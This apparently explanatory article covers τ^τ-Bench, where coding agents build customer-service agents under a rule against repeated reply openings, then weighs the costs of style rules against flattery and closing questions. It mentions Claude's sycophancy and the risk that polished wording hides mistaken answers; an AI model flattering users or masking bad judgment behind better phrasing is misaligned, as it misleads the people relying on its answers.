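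### A benchmark with a rule against repeated openings

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI coding agents can build a customer-service agent from a company's records. The finished agent then serves simulated customers. In 6 of the 53 tasks, it must not use the same phrase template to open more than one reply in a conversation.

A language model enforces the rule. It receives only the openings of the agent's replies, numbered in order, and ignores names, order numbers and similar details, so "I found the tablet order" and "I found the sneaker order" count as a repetition. Two replies may share one common word, such as "Great" or "Thanks", if what follows is different.

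The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built customer-service agents that passed 23.9% of the simulations across all 53 tasks, compared with 82.2% for agents built with an expert's help. Shi and colleagues don't score the phrasing rule separately, and they attribute the largest losses to company policies that the coding agents never read, so the low pass rate isn't evidence that varying the openings is difficult.

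The rule also allows an agent to open three replies with "Certainly!", "Of course!" and "Absolutely!", or to begin every conversation with "Great question!" as long as it doesn't repeat the phrase later in the same conversation. The rule suits a company that doesn't want its agent to sound mechanical to any one customer, but it wouldn't necessarily make empty openers rarer.

### What users can lose

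Removing compliments can make a chatbot seem cold, as some users complained when OpenAI introduced GPT-5. Instructions against flattery can also go too far. In the LessWrong discussion, one user had found no way to reduce Claude's sycophancy without giving it an "edgy" persona, which seemed worse at coding and judging probabilities. A colder style doesn't have to be less accurate, though, as Ibrahim and colleagues showed by training models to be cold.

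Rules about endings can remove useful questions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 replies end with a question, and 450 of those questions are closing offers while 50 ask for clarification. A filter that deletes all 500 saves 450 users a few seconds each, but the other 50 may get an answer that doesn't fit their needs, such as the cooking time for a firm egg yolk when they wanted a runny one. One user in the discussion told the model never to end with a question, which carries the same risk. Another allowed questions only when a request was too vague and clarification would improve the answer. That rule keeps useful questions but is harder to enforce with a word list.

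The most serious drawback is that better wording can hide bad judgment. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned phrases can change the words without changing the judgments, and they recommend testing whether style instructions also affect accuracy and content. Sun and Wang's experiment suggested that removing the compliments may even make a mistaken answer more convincing.
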